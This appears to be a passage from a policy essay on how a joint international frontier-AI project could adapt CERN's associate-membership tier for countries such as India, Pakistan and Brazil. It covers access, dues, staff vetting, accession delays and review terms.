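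India's experience with Anthropic in 2026 shows how graded access works when a company and a government control it. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reported that a few Indian organisations got Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, in early June. The US order to cut off foreign users came later that month. On 27 June, IANS's *US govt clears limited access to Anthropic Mythos 5 AI model* reported that Anthropic could restore access to a newer version for "certain trusted partners".

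India was still negotiating in July, but later in the year its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, got controlled access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. CERT-In tests software in an isolated environment with limited data sets and expects to widen the tests gradually if they prove useful, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. An associate tier could offer much the same kind of access.

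India had no guarantee of reliable long-term access to American AI. S. Krishnan, the top official in its electronics and IT ministry, asked the United States for one because India wants to use models such as Claude in its digital infrastructure. *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) gives health care and agriculture as examples. "We can't have abrupt cut-offs," Krishnan said, as quoted in *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026). The American under secretary Jacob Helberg spoke of releasing models gradually to trusted partners.

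A treaty could improve on this by stating what an associate gets, how much notice it receives before losing it, and where it can appeal. But the project may need to act within hours if someone is using a model to attack a hospital. It could suspend that user at once and still give the associate country several months' notice before reducing access for all its users.

### Staff and security

CERN employs associates' nationals on limited-duration contracts and counts their pay towards the ceiling. In an AI project, salaries would quickly reach that ceiling. If a researcher cost $500,000 a year, 32 Pakistanis would use up all of Pakistan's dues. Skilled people may be the most useful thing the three countries have to offer, so a project would be foolish to turn them away because of a limit meant to stop other governments subsidising those countries. It could leave salaries out of the ceiling.

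Security is the harder problem. Kumar reported in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the US order of June 2026 made Anthropic stop "any foreign national" from using its Fable 5 model. Taken literally, that would bar an Indian engineer living in California. A joint project could hardly function under such a rule, because most of its staff would be foreigners wherever it was based.

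Petropoulos and colleagues want to avoid nationality requirements. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, chose to impose some, but they argue that a "CERN for AI" should not, because it would have to compete with companies for talent. They do expect that dangerous capabilities could one day require much more vetting.

Vetting individuals would be fairer than excluding nationalities, and might also get the project better people. But vetting still depends partly on the applicant's government. Forethought included the five English-speaking countries of the Five Eyes alliance among the founders of its proposed project partly because they already share secret information. An Indian applicant's file would be harder to check, and a Pakistani applicant's probably harder still. Vetting officers might also worry that a government could pressure an employee's family, even if the employee was honest.

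The project could reduce the problem by keeping most work outside the secure area. The European blueprint has in-house teams for sensitive research and separate programmes with universities and companies. Nationals of associate members could join the outside programmes with ordinary checks. For example, a Brazilian working on how to detect errors in a model does not need to handle its weights. They could also apply for the secure teams if they passed the full vetting.

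Physicists from associate countries face no such division at CERN. In an AI project it could cause resentment, particularly if associates' nationals did the routine testing while full members' nationals built the models. The project would have to show that some associates' nationals do get into the secure teams.

### Could the process keep up with AI?

India took at most two years to become an associate of CERN, Pakistan two and a half, and Brazil more than eleven. Such delays matter little in particle physics, because an accelerator runs for decades, but AI chips last about four years on average, according to Petropoulos and colleagues. If a country took as long as Pakistan to join an AI project, the chips in use when it applied would be well into the second half of their lives by the time it joined. A country that took as long as Brazil would miss almost three generations of chips.

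CERN has tried to speed up accession. In 2018 its Council introduced deadlines for the different steps, according to the agreement printed by the Official Gazette of the Republic of Cyprus. But recent applicants still waited well over a year for a decision. The five-year reviews would also be too infrequent for an AI project, which could replace all its chips between one review of a country and the next.

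Part of the delay is useful. A task force needs time to find out whether a country can protect sensitive technology, and parliaments should examine a commitment that might cost $89 million a year. If a project skipped these steps to admit a country faster, its members might later regret the decision.

Provisional access would avoid most of the delay. A ministry could sign a short agreement that gave its researchers compute and let them use the models through an interface while parliament considered the treaty. The provisional stage should have a firm end date, perhaps 18 months after signature, with no extensions, to avoid repeating Brazil's long interim access to the European Southern Observatory. The project would risk little by offering provisional access, because it could withdraw both the compute and the use of the models.

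Reviews should also be more frequent, but not so frequent that countries cannot plan around their access. One solution is to review the level of access every year and membership every five years. A hospital system in India could then count on having some model, though not necessarily the newest.

### What could they do instead?

No other laboratory has a collider like CERN's, so a country that wants its physicists to do experiments at the highest energies has to work with CERN. A joint AI project, however, would have many competitors. Anyone can download the best open-weight models, which are some months behind the strongest commercial ones. A country can run these open-weight models on its own machines, and no foreign government can switch them off.

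This limits how much a joint AI project could withhold from associates. The F-35 programme could make a lower-ranked partner wait longer for its aircraft because the partner had nowhere else to buy one. If an AI project released its models to associates a year late, the associates might already have better models for free.

But being some months behind can matter a lot. While India was waiting for Mythos, CERT-In used other models to look for software flaws. *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) puts these substitutes at 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities but doesn't explain how this was measured. The Indian government still made access to Mythos a priority. A defender whose model is a year older than the attacker's is at a disadvantage, though a school or tax office would probably notice little difference.

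According to Kumar, India is also working on AI infrastructure under its own control to reduce the damage from any future restrictions. Pakistan has fewer alternatives, so guaranteed access might be worth more to it, but it would also have the least bargaining power to secure that access.

There is also a political alternative in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which aims at universal membership. China's plans for AI governance stress equality, sovereignty and development. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts universal membership with clubs of like-minded states, which limit their membership to be more cohesive. A joint project with an associate tier would fall between the two, with a club of full members and a wider group of associates. If the associates got very little, some might prefer an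 equal seat in the Chinese organisation, especially if that came with models or compute.

India and Brazil already have equal seats in the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly richer countries that works on AI policy. Its members take part "on equal footing", according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Pakistan is not on the list of members. The partnership does not run a frontier laboratory, so its richer members give up little by treating all members equally. Still, India and Brazil might reasonably ask why they should accept a lower rank elsewhere.

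### Does a lower rank build trust?

Supporters of graded membership think it lets countries with little history of cooperation start small. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that including trusted partners from outside the EU can improve security by building mutual confidence. CERN's experience offers some support for this. India moved up in steps over 25 years, and Pakistan became an associate member despite being outside the nuclear treaty system. Neither country would probably have joined if CERN had offered only full membership.

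A country can also learn a lot as a junior member. Its officials would see how the project tests its models, and its engineers would get experience that is hard to find at home. CIPESA, an African internet policy organisation, wants a global facility for public compute. It suggests that a "CERN for AI" could connect research centres and give innovators and researchers from developing countries access. Its argument does not depend on those countries having equal votes.

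Critics would reply that junior partners tend to stay junior. In a joint statement of July 2026, two coalitions of civil society groups said that AI had "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development", according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*. The National (2026) reported that Carme Artigas, who co-chaired the UN's advisory body on AI, had called the exclusion of non-western views from global AI frameworks a "new way of techno-colonialism". Neither statement was about associate membership, and an associate tier would partly remedy the exclusion Artigas criticised. But a tier in which poor countries pay, obey the rules and have no vote could easily attract the same criticism.

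India hosted the AI Impact Summit in 2026, the first of the series in the Global South. Afterwards, South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) emphasised the need for fairer access to AI resources. An associate tier could provide that access without giving India more power. Fairer access would be welcome to people who object mainly to the concentration of power, but it would not address their objection.

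The critics have a strong argument, because none of the three countries has moved up to full membership of CERN. The main obstacle was the price rather than distrust, so they could be reliable associates for 20 years and still be unable to afford full membership.

A joint AI project could avoid this by separating access from voting power. A country's votes might depend on what it pays, while its access to sensitive work would depend on its security and conduct. Brazil could then earn access to better models through good security, without paying another $800 million a year. For the promise of promotion to be credible, the full members would have to publish the standards in advance and let independent reviewers judge whether a country met them.

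### An adapted associate tier

The table sketches a version of CERN's status for a project that builds frontier models. The figures are only starting points for negotiation.

| Feature | At CERN | In an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Dues | About 10% of full dues, in cash | 10%, partly payable in compute, with a matching share of any profits |
| Return | Contracts and jobs up to the value of the dues | Compute worth up to half of the dues; a separate four-year limit on contracts; salaries don't count |
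| Decisions | A seat without a vote | The same, plus the right to test models, reports on serious incidents and a veto on cuts to its own share |
| Results | Everything published | Open safety research and a guaranteed amount of model use; no weights at first |
| Staff | Limited-duration contracts | Open programmes for all associates; secure teams after individual vetting |
| Joining | Rights begin after ratification | Provisional access for up to 18 months |
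| Review | Normally every five years | Access every year, membership every five |
| Losing access | No guaranteed notice | Six months' notice, except for misuse or a security breach |

These changes answer several of the objections. Metered use keeps a cheap membership from becoming a large subsidy, and countries that can't sell chips get compute in return. Provisional access lets researchers start before a treaty is ready. Notice and guaranteed use provide much of what India asked the United States for. A country that protects sensitive models well can get better ones.

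Pakistan would probably still struggle with the dues and the vetting. It might do better to accept Forethought's free benefits for countries in good standing, if that project existed, than to pay $16 million a year. Full members would also still decide whether a model is safe to release, and could release it even if associates reported a danger they had found in testing. A right to delay a release for a month while independent experts examined the evidence would help associates, though a project racing against companies would be reluctant to grant it.

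Access itself is the hardest thing to guarantee, because the machines have to be in some country and would be subject to its export laws. If a host government ordered the project to cut off foreigners, as the United States ordered Anthropic to do, six months' notice in an associate's agreement might not protect the associate's access. The founding treaty could bar hosts from doing this, and the project could run its models in several countries so that no single order would stop them. Full members also have reason to want both protections, since a host could cut them off too.
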